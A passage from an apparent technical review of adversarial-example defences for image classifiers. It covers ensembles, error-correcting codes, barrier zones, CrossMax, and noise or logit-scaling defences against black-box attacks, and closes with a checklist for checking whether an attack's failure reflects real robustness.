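RayS would also find the double flip if those two coordinates formed one of its blocks. In a real picture, the two may be far apart, so any block that contains both also contains many others.

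If the defence averaged the two members' scores, the stall would disappear. The average lead is 2 and falls at rates of (−0.5, −0.5, 3), so the radius would shrink from 1 to 0.67 after the first flip and to 0.5 after the second.

### How much farther the attacker has to go

A redundant defence is really more robust only if the nearest adversarial example is farther away. Suppose each member's boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance r from the picture, and the normals are perpendicular. A perturbation that fools m members needs a component of length r along each of their normals, so its total length is

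$$r\sqrt{m}$$

Fooling ten such members takes a perturbation of 3.2r, and fooling three out of five takes 1.7r. No attack can succeed with a shorter perturbation, so the gain in robustness is real. The gain can be larger under an L-infinity bound. For example, if all the gradient entries have the same size and two members' gradients agree in sign on half of the coordinates, fooling both members takes twice the change per coordinate needed to fool either one alone.

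Members that share a weakness add much less. If every pair of normals has a cosine of c, the required length is

$$r\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)c}}$$

As m grows, this approaches r/√c. With a cosine of 0.5, even a thousand members would not push the nearest adversarial example beyond 1.41r.

The same correlation makes the attacker's search easier:

| Cosine between normals | Random direction fools three of five | Probes that stay misclassified at a ten-member corner | Length needed to fool all ten |
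|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,024 | 3.2r |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 11 | 1.35r |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | r |

At a cosine of 0.5, the chance that a hundred probes at the corner would all miss is less than 1 in 10,000. Correlation also removes the stall in the RayS example, because if both members had their negative weight on the same coordinate, one flip would help against both.

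When the members are unrelated, each extra member doubles the number of probes needed at the corner, while the distance grows only as the square root of the number of members. A failed attack can therefore make the defence look much more robust than it is.

Devvrit and colleagues measured correlation by attacking pairs of networks separately and comparing the perturbations. Under PGD, the average cosine similarity was between 0.24 and 0.51 when both networks used the same training method, and between 0.20 and 0.44 when they used different methods. This suggests that robust networks share much of their weakness, although the perturbations are not exactly boundary normals.

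In *Safe Machine Learning and Defeating Adversarial Attacks*, Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues tested a defence in which an attacker must evade up to 16 checkers at once. Each checker examines the internal features of a handwritten-digit network and raises an alarm if those features look unlike the ones normal pictures produce. If the checkers were unrelated, evading 16 of them would take about four times the L2 distance. When the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, the distance rose by a factor of only 1.38 with a strict limit on false alarms and 1.57 with a looser one. These factors correspond to cosines of about 0.5 and 0.4 in the formula above.

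The comparison is rough, since a checker is not a classifier with a boundary at distance r. The distances may also describe mainly the easier pictures, because the defence still stopped 66% of the attacks with the strict limit and 84% with the looser one. But the 16 checkers raised many false alarms, on 8.4% and 27.6% of legitimate pictures respectively. Going from eight checkers to 16 raised the distance from 1.31 to 1.38 with the strict limit and lowered it from 1.63 to 1.57 with the looser one.

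### Votes among ordinary and robust networks

An attacker with full access can replace the vote with a function that has a useful gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) to attack EMPIR, a majority vote among three networks that compute with different numerical precision. They averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the average. The average doesn't match the vote exactly, because fooling two networks is enough to change the vote but the attack also tries to fool the third. Even so, the attack cut accuracy to 1.5% at a bound of 0.031. EMPIR's own evaluation had reported 13.5% accuracy at 0.1, a bound more than three times as large.

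Tramèr and colleagues also broke a defence that averages its members' probabilities but trains them to disagree about the wrong classes. Its reported accuracy was 48.4% at a bound of 0.01. Tripling PGD's step size reduced this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps from ten to 250 reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different gradient attack, which follows the decision boundary from a misclassified picture towards the original, reduced it to 0%. The original attacks had stopped too early, and averaging had not hidden the useful direction.

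Devvrit and colleagues built votes from networks that were already robust, and found that attacking the sum of the logits was no longer good enough. Their best attack looks at the members that still answer correctly, picks the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability, and takes one gradient step against it. It then checks all the members again and may switch to another. At a bound of 8/255, three votes kept the following accuracy:

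| Members | Gradient attack on summed logits | RayS | Gradient attack on the weakest correct member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks | 58.9% | 62.6% | 54.9% |
| Two TRADES, one ordinary adversarial training | 65.0% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| TRADES, MART and ordinary adversarial training | 65.2% | 62.6% | 57.3% |

RayS, which Devvrit and colleagues included to check for gradient masking, overstated robustness by 5 to 8 points. For the two mixed votes, it still overstated robustness less than the attack on summed logits did, so it would have helped a tester who had run only that attack. The vote probably causes only part of the overstatement, since RayS also overstates the robustness of most single robust networks.

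The vote's real gain was small. Three TRADES networks kept 54.9%, compared with 54.1% for one. The mixed vote in the last row kept 57.3%, compared with 54.9% for its best member. These gains are roughly what the geometry would suggest. Fooling two members takes 1.16r when the cosine is 0.485, as for a pair of TRADES networks, and 1.29r when it is 0.20, as for TRADES and ordinary adversarial training. Choosing the best three networks from a pool of seven methods raised the vote to 59.8%, but one of the three kept 57.6% alone.

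### Error-correcting output codes

In a majority vote, all members solve the same problem, whereas error-correcting output codes give each member a different one. Each class has a codeword, a string of N bits, and each member predicts one bit. On CIFAR-10, for example, one member might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. The defence returns the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted string.

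The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of bits in which they differ. If every pair differs in at least θ bits, the defence can correct

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\theta - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong bits. A good 16-bit code for ten classes has θ = 8 and corrects any three errors. Four errors in the wrong places can produce a tie. A majority vote of 16 members is harder to overturn, since nine would have to fail in the same way. The case for codes is that members with different tasks should be less likely to fail together.

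Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, used such codes as a defence. They warned that correlated errors reduce the effective distance between codewords, because one perturbation then flips several bits. To reduce the correlation, they divided the bits among four separate networks. With 32 bits, they reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a bound of 0.031, compared with 47% for a standard adversarially trained network.

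The arrangement still left many bits dependent on one another. Each network produced eight of the 32 bits, and a code with θ = 16 corrects only seven errors. A perturbation to the input could therefore flip all eight bits from one network, which is more than the code was guaranteed to correct.

The way the defence combined its bits also weakened the attacks. Before comparing the output with the codewords, it passed each member's raw output z through tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. This limits any one member's influence, as a vote does, but it also flattens the score. At z = 5, the slope of tanh is 0.00018, so a small change in z would barely alter the score that SPSA measures. Tramèr and colleagues found that the published code followed this kind of squashing with logarithms and a softmax, a numerically very unstable sequence. They removed these operations and attacked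 the raw outputs, which brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five starting points per class, reduced it to under 5%.

That result left open whether codes would help if the members were truly separate. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, tested this with 16-bit codes, varying how many members shared their early layers. They used several gradient attacks designed for the defence, with and without tanh, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy under the strongest L-infinity attack at a bound of 0.031 was:

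| Design | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks, probabilities added | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| 16-bit code, groups of four share layers | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| 16-bit code, pairs share layers | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| 16-bit code, no shared layers | 85.8% | 26.4% |

Separating the members helped a lot, and the gain persisted under attacks aimed at the raw outputs, so it was probably not all masking. Adding more members did not help further. A 32-bit code with fully separate members kept 25.0%, even though it corrects seven errors instead of three.

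The 26.4% is still an upper bound, and Philippon and Gagné's results show how much measured accuracy depends on the attack. One version of PGD left the 16 ordinary networks with 61.3% accuracy, while another broke them completely. For the fully separate code, accuracy fell from 41.1% to 26.4% when they saved any successful image found during the run instead of checking only the last one. They ran no black-box attacks.

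*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports improving on Verma and Swami's design by up to 17.4 points on CIFAR-10. This gain is hard to interpret when a better attack lowers the baseline's result by more than 50 points.

### Barrier zones

Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Besting the Black-Box*, combined unanimity with secret changes to the input. Their defence runs up to eight networks. Each network resizes the picture to a different size, from 32 by 32 to 104 by 104 pixels, and adds its own fixed, secret pattern. On CIFAR-10, the pattern changes about 35% of the values by up to half the full range, so each network has to be trained on pictures altered in the same way. If the networks disagree about a picture, the defence rejects it. These rejected pictures form a barrier zone between the classes, which an attacker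 has to cross completely.

The secret transformations are meant to reduce correlation between the networks. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues also tested two networks with different architectures but no transformations, and found that the combination offered no security against black-box attacks. One perturbation usually fools both networks, so requiring them to agree adds little protection.

The best designs had a reported robust accuracy above 85% on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The attacks included HopSkipJump, RayS with 10,000 queries per picture, and several attacks through substitute networks. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.05, the eight-network version kept 92.6% accuracy against attacks through substitutes trained on the defence's own answers. The best result under HopSkipJump and RayS, 87%, came from a version that picks six of the eight networks at random for each query, and this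 randomness separately disrupts both attacks.

These percentages cover only pictures that the defence classified correctly before the attack, and they count a rejected picture as a success for the defence, so they are not robust accuracy in the usual sense. An attacker who only wants to stop the system recognising a picture may need to fool just one of the eight networks.

The defence also rejects or misclassifies many ordinary pictures. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) tested the same kind of design, called buffer zones, with eight networks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell 17 points, from about 93% without the defence to 76%. If the 92.6% applies to the pictures that are still classified correctly, about 70% of all pictures are either correctly classified or rejected after the attack.

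*Beware the Black-Box* supports the claim that the design resists attacks that use substitute models. Under one such attack, accuracy was 66.7 points higher than for an undefended network. Error-correcting codes and the ensemble trained to disagree did slightly worse than no defence in most of the CIFAR-10 tests. But the study did not include HopSkipJump or RayS, and neither paper tested barrier zones against an attacker who knew the secret patterns. The model's owner knows them and could run gradient attacks directly on all eight networks.

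A hard-label attacker could also learn more from rejections. Standard HopSkipJump and RayS search for the point where all members have failed, and treat a rejection as an unsuccessful query. But if the defence accepted the original picture, a rejection means that at least one member has changed its answer. The distance to the first rejection is the smallest of the members' radii, and an attacker could try to reduce it before searching for a perturbation that fools every member.

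### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, obtained most of their members from a single network. Their defence has three parts:

- **Stacked resolutions.** The defence makes four copies of a CIFAR-10 picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarges them to a common size and feeds them to the network together. It also adds noise and randomly shifts each copy and changes its contrast and colour.
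- **Layer votes.** A small linear classifier reads each intermediate layer and makes its own prediction.
- **CrossMax.** A rule based on the median or the k-th highest score combines these predictions, or those of several networks.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks and reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's version for randomised models, at a bound of 8/255 and without adversarial training. This was close to the best results on the RobustBench leaderboard, but a later re-evaluation found the defence far less robust. The original figure also came from only 128 images, so sampling error alone is about eight points either way.

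The evidence for layer votes comes from an experiment with a 152-layer network. Most intermediate layers still assigned images altered to fool the final layer to their original class, and attacks on early layers did not fool late ones. The experiment shows that an attack aimed at one layer does not carry over to the others, but it doesn't rule out a perturbation that fools them all, because none of the attacks was designed to do that.

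CrossMax combines the members' scores in three steps. First, it subtracts each member's highest score from all of that member's scores, so its top class scores 0 and the others are negative. Next, for each class, it subtracts the highest score that any member now gives that class. Finally, it takes each class's median score over the members, or the third-highest score when the members are layers of one network.

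In a test with ten separate networks at a bound of 4/255, a plain median kept 4% accuracy and CrossMax kept 22%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran further tests on another of their models and concluded that CrossMax was very unlikely to be masking gradients by accident. The arithmetic of CrossMax's median version gives reason to doubt this. As long as more than half of the ensemble's members prefer the correct class, that class's combined score is exactly 0 and no other class can exceed it. The score stays constant, as a vote count would, so only the wrong classes' scores can guide an attack.

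Those scores can be misleading. Suppose three members all prefer the correct class, and consider a single wrong class. The table gives that class's score after the first step, which is how far it trails the correct class in each member. The combined score is the median minus the maximum:

| Change | First member | Second member | Third member | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −4 | −6 | −3 |
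| First member moves towards an error | −0.5 | −4 | −6 | −3.5 |
| Second member moves towards an error | −1 | −3 | −6 | −2 |
| Third member moves towards an error | −1 | −4 | −5 | −3 |

An attacker wants to raise the wrong class's combined score. That score rises when the second member moves closer to an error, doesn't change when the third does, and falls when the first does. SPSA would therefore step away from the first member's error, making the member closest to failing more certain of the correct answer. PGD would do the same, even with exact gradients.

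## Randomised defences and noisy answers

CrossMax can make SPSA's gradient estimates misleading even when it returns the same scores every time for the same picture. Many defences add randomness, so the same picture can get different answers on different queries. A defence can add noise to the picture before classifying it, alter the scores afterwards, or pick one of several networks at random for each query. Each method disturbs the small score differences that SPSA relies on, and some also change the predicted label.

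### What noise does to a finite difference

SPSA subtracts the scores of two opposite probes and divides by 2δ, where δ is the probe size. Suppose each score contains independent noise with standard deviation s. The noise in the difference is then s√2, and dividing by 2δ leaves an error of s/(δ√2) in the measured slope. SPSA multiplies that slope by a direction of squared length D and averages over n directions, which adds Ds²/(2δ²n) to the expected squared length of the estimate. If G is the length of the true gradient, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient becomes

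$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{D-1}{n} + \dfrac{D s^2}{2\delta^2 G^2 n}}}$$

The answers to opposite probes typically differ by 2δG. When the noise is as large as this difference (s = 2δG), the last term is 2D/n, and the attacker needs about three times as many directions to reach the same accuracy as without noise. With 1,000 directions on CIFAR-10, this noise lowers the cosine from 0.50 to 0.31.

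Noise in the input has the same effect. If the defence adds noise of standard deviation ν to every colour value, a locally linear score changes by about νG, so s = νG. The gradient length then cancels, and the last term becomes Dν²/(2δ²n), which for fixed D and n depends only on the ratio of the defence's noise to the attacker's probe size.

When the defence picks a network at random, the two probes may reach different networks. Suppose three networks have margins of 2, 3 and 5 logits on the same picture, each with a gradient of length 10. With δ = 0.01, opposite probes typically differ by 0.2 logits, while switching networks changes the margin by 1 to 3 logits. Since s is about 1.25, by the formula the attack needs 79 times as many directions.

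The attacker can use fewer queries if each network is deterministic. Repeated queries on one picture then return only three different scores, and it takes 5.5 queries on average to see all three. Scores differ much more between networks than between the two probes, so the attacker can tell which two scores came from the same network and subtract one from the other.

### Longer probes and repeated queries

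A longer probe produces a larger difference, so the same noise does less damage. For a gradient of length 10, the attacker needs this many times as many directions as without noise:

| Noise in the score (logits) | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 201 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 20,001 | 201 | 23 |

A longer probe gives a less local estimate of the slope. Tripling δ cuts the noise term to a ninth but makes the error from the curved loss about nine times as large. At δ = 0.03, each probe is also at an L2 distance of 1.66 from the current CIFAR-10 image, more than three times the usual L2 bound.

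The attacker can also repeat each query M times and average the answers, though this is a poor use of queries for SPSA. Averaging divides s² by M, but a fixed number of queries then covers only 1/M as many directions, so the noise term stays the same and the (D − 1)/n term becomes M times as large. In the example where s = 2δG, testing 1,000 directions once each gives a cosine of 0.31, while testing 100 directions ten times each gives 0.16.

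Averaging repeated answers is more useful for attacks that compare two scores and keep the better picture, as Square Attack does. If a change lowers the true margin by a fifth of s, a single comparison gets the sign wrong 44% of the time. Averaging 25 answers on each side reduces this to 24%, and averaging 100 reduces it to 8%.

### Random Noise Defense

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied the simplest randomised defence, which adds fresh normally distributed noise to every image it receives. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed much the same defence and pointed out that query attacks assume the output corresponds exactly to the image sent.

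Qin and colleagues also identified the ratio ν/δ as the deciding quantity. They analysed a one-sided difference, which compares a probe with the unprobed picture. Those two points are half as far apart as opposite probes, so the noise term is four times as large. Their theorem's upper bound on the number of queries grows with (ν/δ + 0.71)². In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object that a defence needs a lower bound. An upper bound gives a number of queries that is enough for the attacker, but doesn't show that fewer would fail.

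The experiments are better evidence. *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) lists how often the NES attack failed with an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries:

| Network | Probe size | No noise | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.0001 | 0.0% | 62.1% | 68.8% |
| | 0.001 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 48.4% |
| | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
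| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.0001 | 13.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% |
| | 0.001 | 11.7% | 71.1% | 76.2% |
| | 0.01 | 5.0% | 17.9% | 31.3% |

With a probe size of 0.001, noise of 0.01 appeared to protect 44% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. With a probe ten times as large, it protected none of them. Increasing the probe size further can weaken the attack, however. On the ImageNet network without noise, NES failed on 22.8% of pictures at a probe size of 0.05.

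Averaging repeated answers, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), helped NES much less than a longer probe did. With ν = 0.02 and a probe size of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, averaging 20 answers per query, with 20 times the budget, reduced the failure rate from 48.4% to 32.7%, while the longer probe reduced it to 6.0% at the original budget. When Qin and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 queries on ImageNet, averaging ten answers had the effects that the calculation predicts. It raised NES's failure rate slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, but halved Square Attack's, from 35.3% to 17.1%.

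They also prove a bound in which some effect of the noise remains however much the attacker averages. The remaining term arises because the proof bounds the noise's effect on the average score separately at each probe. If the loss has constant curvature, that effect is the same at both probes and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the bound may not describe a real limit.

On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% with noise of 0.02. When Qin and colleagues tuned the probe size and the number of repeats to favour the attacker, NES failed on only 5% of pictures and Square Attack on 11.6%. Fine-tuning the network on noisy pictures let them raise the noise to 0.05 with 92.4% clean accuracy, and the failure rates rose to 51.6% for NES and 37.8% for Square Attack.

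### When the noise also changes labels

Input noise can push a picture across a nearby decision boundary, so it disturbs hard-label attacks as well. Qin and colleagues measured these failure rates under an L-infinity bound:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, ν = 0.02 | ImageNet, no noise | ImageNet, ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 2.8% | 93.5% | 17.4% | 97.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.2% | 62.3% | 15.0% | 87.9% |
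| RayS | 0.0% | 21.0% | 6.7% | 32.6% |

Noise disrupts HopSkipJump because its probes are so short. With its L2 settings and a distance of 1 from the original CIFAR-10 picture, noise of 0.02 moves the picture about 3,400 times as far along the boundary's normal as a typical probe does, so the label depends almost entirely on the defence's noise. RayS compares whole sign patterns at much larger radii, so the labels it receives are more reliable, although a single label flipped by noise can still make a bisection return the wrong radius.

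Random labels also make it harder to tell when an attack has succeeded. If a picture gets the wrong label 1% of the time, an attacker who queries it 1,000 times will almost certainly see at least one error. Counting that error as a successful attack would understate the classifier's robustness. This problem cannot occur with a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same picture the same label.

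### Random Logit Scaling

Other defences alter only the scores. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by a random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the label and the accuracy stay the same. The ratio between any two probabilities p_i and p_j becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

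Suppose a two-class network gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. With m = 0.5 the defence reports 0.55 and 0.45, and with m = 10 it reports 0.98 and 0.02. The gap between the classes varies from 0.10 to 0.97 for the same picture, so the effect of a small probe is hard to detect.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. Drawing the scaling factor m between 0.5 and 1,000 cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43.1%, SignHunter's from 100% to 17.9% and NES's from 99.5% to 73.0%. With input noise of 0.02, Square Attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time, and the model's accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points. But the scaling made the scores less trustworthy for ordinary users. The expected calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.5%.

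In a separate test, Square Attack succeeded on 44.5% of pictures with 1,000 queries and on the same 44.5% with 5,000. Dashtbani and colleagues take such small gains as a sign of "genuine robustness", but a stalled search would produce the same curve. If the attack once draws a small m and stores the resulting low margin, later improvements will look worse. Because the defence changes no labels, every adversarial example for the undefended network still works, and Square Attack had found one for every picture.

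Their adaptive test averages k answers for each picture Square Attack tries. It succeeded on these shares of pictures:

| Answers averaged | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 | Input noise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 57.0% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 74.2% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% | 84.9% |

The first two rows cover 2,000 pictures and the others 1,000, so small differences between them mean little. But a test that stopped at ten answers would have missed most of the wider range's weakness.

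An attacker who knows the defence does not need to average. In the paper's threat model, the defence returns the scaled logits, so the attacker can cancel m by dividing the gap between the top two logits by the gap between the first and third. For logits of 4, 3 and 1, this ratio is 1/3. The ratio reaches zero exactly at the decision boundary. AutoAttack already includes a loss of this kind. If the service returns probabilities instead, differences between their logarithms give the same ratio, unless m is so large that some probabilities round to zero.

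### Dashed Line Defense

Deterministic defences can also report false scores. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) changes the reported margin so that it sometimes rises where the true margin falls. Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success against the sine-shaped version of AAA from 45.8% to 81.4% by reversing the attack's direction after every ten unsuccessful steps. Fu and colleagues found the same weakness and designed Dashed Line Defense so that attackers can't rely on either direction.

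The defence divides the true margin L into intervals of length τ, and each interval into narrow bands that belong alternately to an upper and a lower branch. If b is the start of the interval and h is a number between 0 and 1, the reported margin is

$$\text{upper: } b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b), \qquad \text{lower: } b + h\tau - h(L-b)$$

On the upper branch, the reported margin falls with the true one. On the lower branch, it rises as the true margin falls. With Fu and colleagues' settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, an attack might see:

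| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Upper | 3.90 |
| 2.8 | Lower | 0.96 |
| 2.7 | Upper | 3.69 |
| 1.9 | Lower | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | Lower | 1.74 |

An attack that accepts only lower reported margins will move from 3.0 to 2.8 and then stop, because every true margin between 2.8 and 0 looks worse. It can escape only by crossing the decision boundary in a single step.

Fu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures with four versions of Square Attack, using a bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. One version accepts worse pictures with a fixed probability, and another, simulated annealing, does so less and less often over time. A WideResNet-50 kept the following accuracy:

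| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Input noise of 0.02 | AAA, sine version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing direction | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accepting worse pictures | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

They conclude that Dashed Line Defense is the strongest defence because its lowest accuracy, 60.9%, is higher than that of any other. But that figure comes from simulated annealing, a weak attack that left even the undefended network with 58.1%, so the defence added less than three points. The standard attack found adversarial examples for 98.4% of the pictures on the undefended network. Because the defence again leaves the labels unchanged, these examples also fool the defended network, so its true robust accuracy is at most 1.6%.

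The defence is also easy to undo for anyone who knows τ and h. Within each interval, the upper branch's output is never below b + hτ and the lower branch's is never above it, so the reported margin shows which branch produced it. A reported margin of 0.96 is below 1.8, so it comes from the lower branch, and the true margin is (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8. This calculation needs only one query and works for the randomised version too, but none of the four attacks used it.

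*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposes another deterministic, label-preserving defence, which uses the network's own gradients to choose false scores that lead the attacker in a poor direction. With 1,000 queries on an ImageNet vision transformer, adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.1% of images, compared with 36.2% for Random Logit Scaling and 40.5% for AAA, but the standard Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.8%. One of the two adaptive attacks averaged ten answers to each query, which wastes nine of them because the defence always returns the same answer. The other was the direction-reversing attack built for AAA.

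### A random choice among three networks

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe classifiers that look far more robust than they are. They placed a small denoising network as a front end before an ordinary classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The combined model is fully differentiable, yet PGD barely affected it. They then built randomised ensembles, which answer each query with one of three such models.

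On 200 ImageNet pictures with an L-infinity bound of 4/255, ResNet-18 classifiers kept the following accuracy:

| Classifier | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Zeroth-order PGD | Adaptive gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 69% | 0% | 2% | 23% | |
| One network with front end | 70% | 68% | 2% | 23% | 0% |
| Random choice of three | 69% | 0% | 2% | 23% | |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 70% | 68% | 48% | 33% | 0% |

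The front end hardly changes the picture, so the adaptive attack ignores it when computing the gradient and uses the gradient of the classifier alone. Boytsov and colleagues did not run this attack on networks that PGD had already broken.

With a single model, accuracy was 68% under PGD but only 2% under Square Attack, which exposed the gradient masking. Adding the random choice made the masking much harder to detect with black-box attacks. Accuracy was then 48% under Square Attack and 33% under zeroth-order PGD, although the adaptive attack still reduced it to about 0%.

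On ImageNet, a random choice among three networks without front ends gave the same results as one network. Perhaps the three were copies of the same pretrained network, in which case choosing among them would add no noise. On CIFAR-10, the random choice alone was enough to defend against zeroth-order attacks. With a bound of 8/255, a single ResNet-18 kept 1% accuracy under Square Attack and 3% under zeroth-order PGD, while a random choice among three kept 76% and 66%. Plain PGD reduced that ensemble to 2%.

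Boytsov and colleagues got their most misleading result by starting from CIFAR-10 networks with mild adversarial training, at a bound of 2/255, and attacking them at 8/255. They adapted this attack by generating adversarial examples against the classifier without its front end, then feeding them to the complete model.

| Classifier | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | After adding Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
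|---|---|---|---|
| One model with front end | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice of three | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

Choosing at random raised accuracy under the full AutoAttack suite by about 50 points, but raised accuracy under the adaptive attack by only three, which is within sampling error for 500 pictures. AutoAttack warns users when it detects a randomised model, but the version it recommends for such models contains only gradient attacks, which had failed here.

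### Is there enough randomness to matter?

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that many defences of this kind add too little randomness to stop even plain PGD. Earlier evaluations had broken five of them by averaging gradients over 10 to 1,000 random draws at each step. Gao and colleagues used one draw per step and adjusted the number and size of the steps. Their attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of pictures. Their attack on random resizing and padding used 200 gradients, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack. Many small steps average out the randomness by themselves, just as they average out the errors in SPSA's estimates.

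PGD uses the gradient directly, while a black-box attacker has to estimate it by subtracting two noisy scores and dividing by a small number, which amplifies the noise. Randomness too weak to hinder PGD can therefore ruin a finite-difference estimate. The CIFAR-10 ensemble, for example, kept 2% accuracy under PGD and 66% under zeroth-order PGD. Greater variety among the members can weaken plain PGD too. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three different architectures with mild adversarial training, accuracy was 64% under plain PGD but 29% under AutoAttack, which averages gradients over random draws.

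Gao and colleagues' other objection concerns defences with plenty of randomness. To keep its accuracy, such a defence has to train the classifier to ignore the random changes, and a classifier that ignores them completely behaves as if the defence were absent. They illustrate this with one input number, drawn from a normal distribution around −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of the number. The defence first adds a random shift with a mean of 1. If the shift also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the number by 0.5, their formulas give:

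| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many shifts | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues define robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The random shift raises that share until the vote cancels the shift. But the shift always lowers robust accuracy under the usual definition, which counts all inputs.

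Defences that alter only the scores avoid this trade-off, because they never change a label. Their proponents can reasonably claim that score-based attacks then need more queries, and Dashtbani and colleagues add that the extra queries make an attacker easier to detect. This may help a service that limits queries and must return scores, but an attacker can ignore the scores and run RayS on the labels, with no more queries than on the undefended network.

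## What to do when the attack finds nothing

An outside attacker who gets noisy or false scores can do little except send more queries. The model's owner can also switch off the noise, read each member's vote, or plant a weakness to see whether the attack finds it. An owner whose attack has found few or no adversarial examples should use that access to check the search before reporting high robustness. These steps start with the cheapest:

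1. Run the attack with the same settings on an undefended copy of the model.
2. Raise the budget until more queries or steps stop lowering the accuracy.
3. Try probes ten times shorter and ten times longer.
4. Plot the loss on a flat slice of input space around a few surviving pictures.
5. Plant adversarial examples in the model and count how many the attack finds.
6. Fix the defence's random choices, or average over many of them.
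7. Replace a vote, median or similar rule with a plain mean, attack that copy, and send the resulting pictures to the full defence.
8. Save the successful pictures and check them with a separate program.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, applied most of these steps to the defence that combines the predictions of a network's layers by the CrossMax rule. They used the defence's published code to train one network on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. With an L-infinity bound of 8/255, AutoAttack left the two networks with 61.8% and 47.9% accuracy, in line with the developers' figures. In the revised version of February 2025, Zhang and colleagues' attacks reduced these accuracies to about 11% and 14%. They did not test the larger, unreleased models that produced the defence's best results.

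### Checking the attack's settings

A working attack with an adequate query budget should fool an undefended copy of the model on nearly every picture at the usual perturbation bounds. If it doesn't, the problem is in the attack, and common causes are a wrong pixel scale or too few queries. The copy should differ from the defended model only in the defence, like the networks that Boytsov and colleagues tested with and without a front end.

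Another quick check is to run the attack on the defended model itself with an L-infinity bound of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. At this bound, every colour value can reach mid-grey, so an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square. A deterministic classifier gives that square one label, which is right for at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. If accuracy stays above 10%, the attack has missed adversarial examples.

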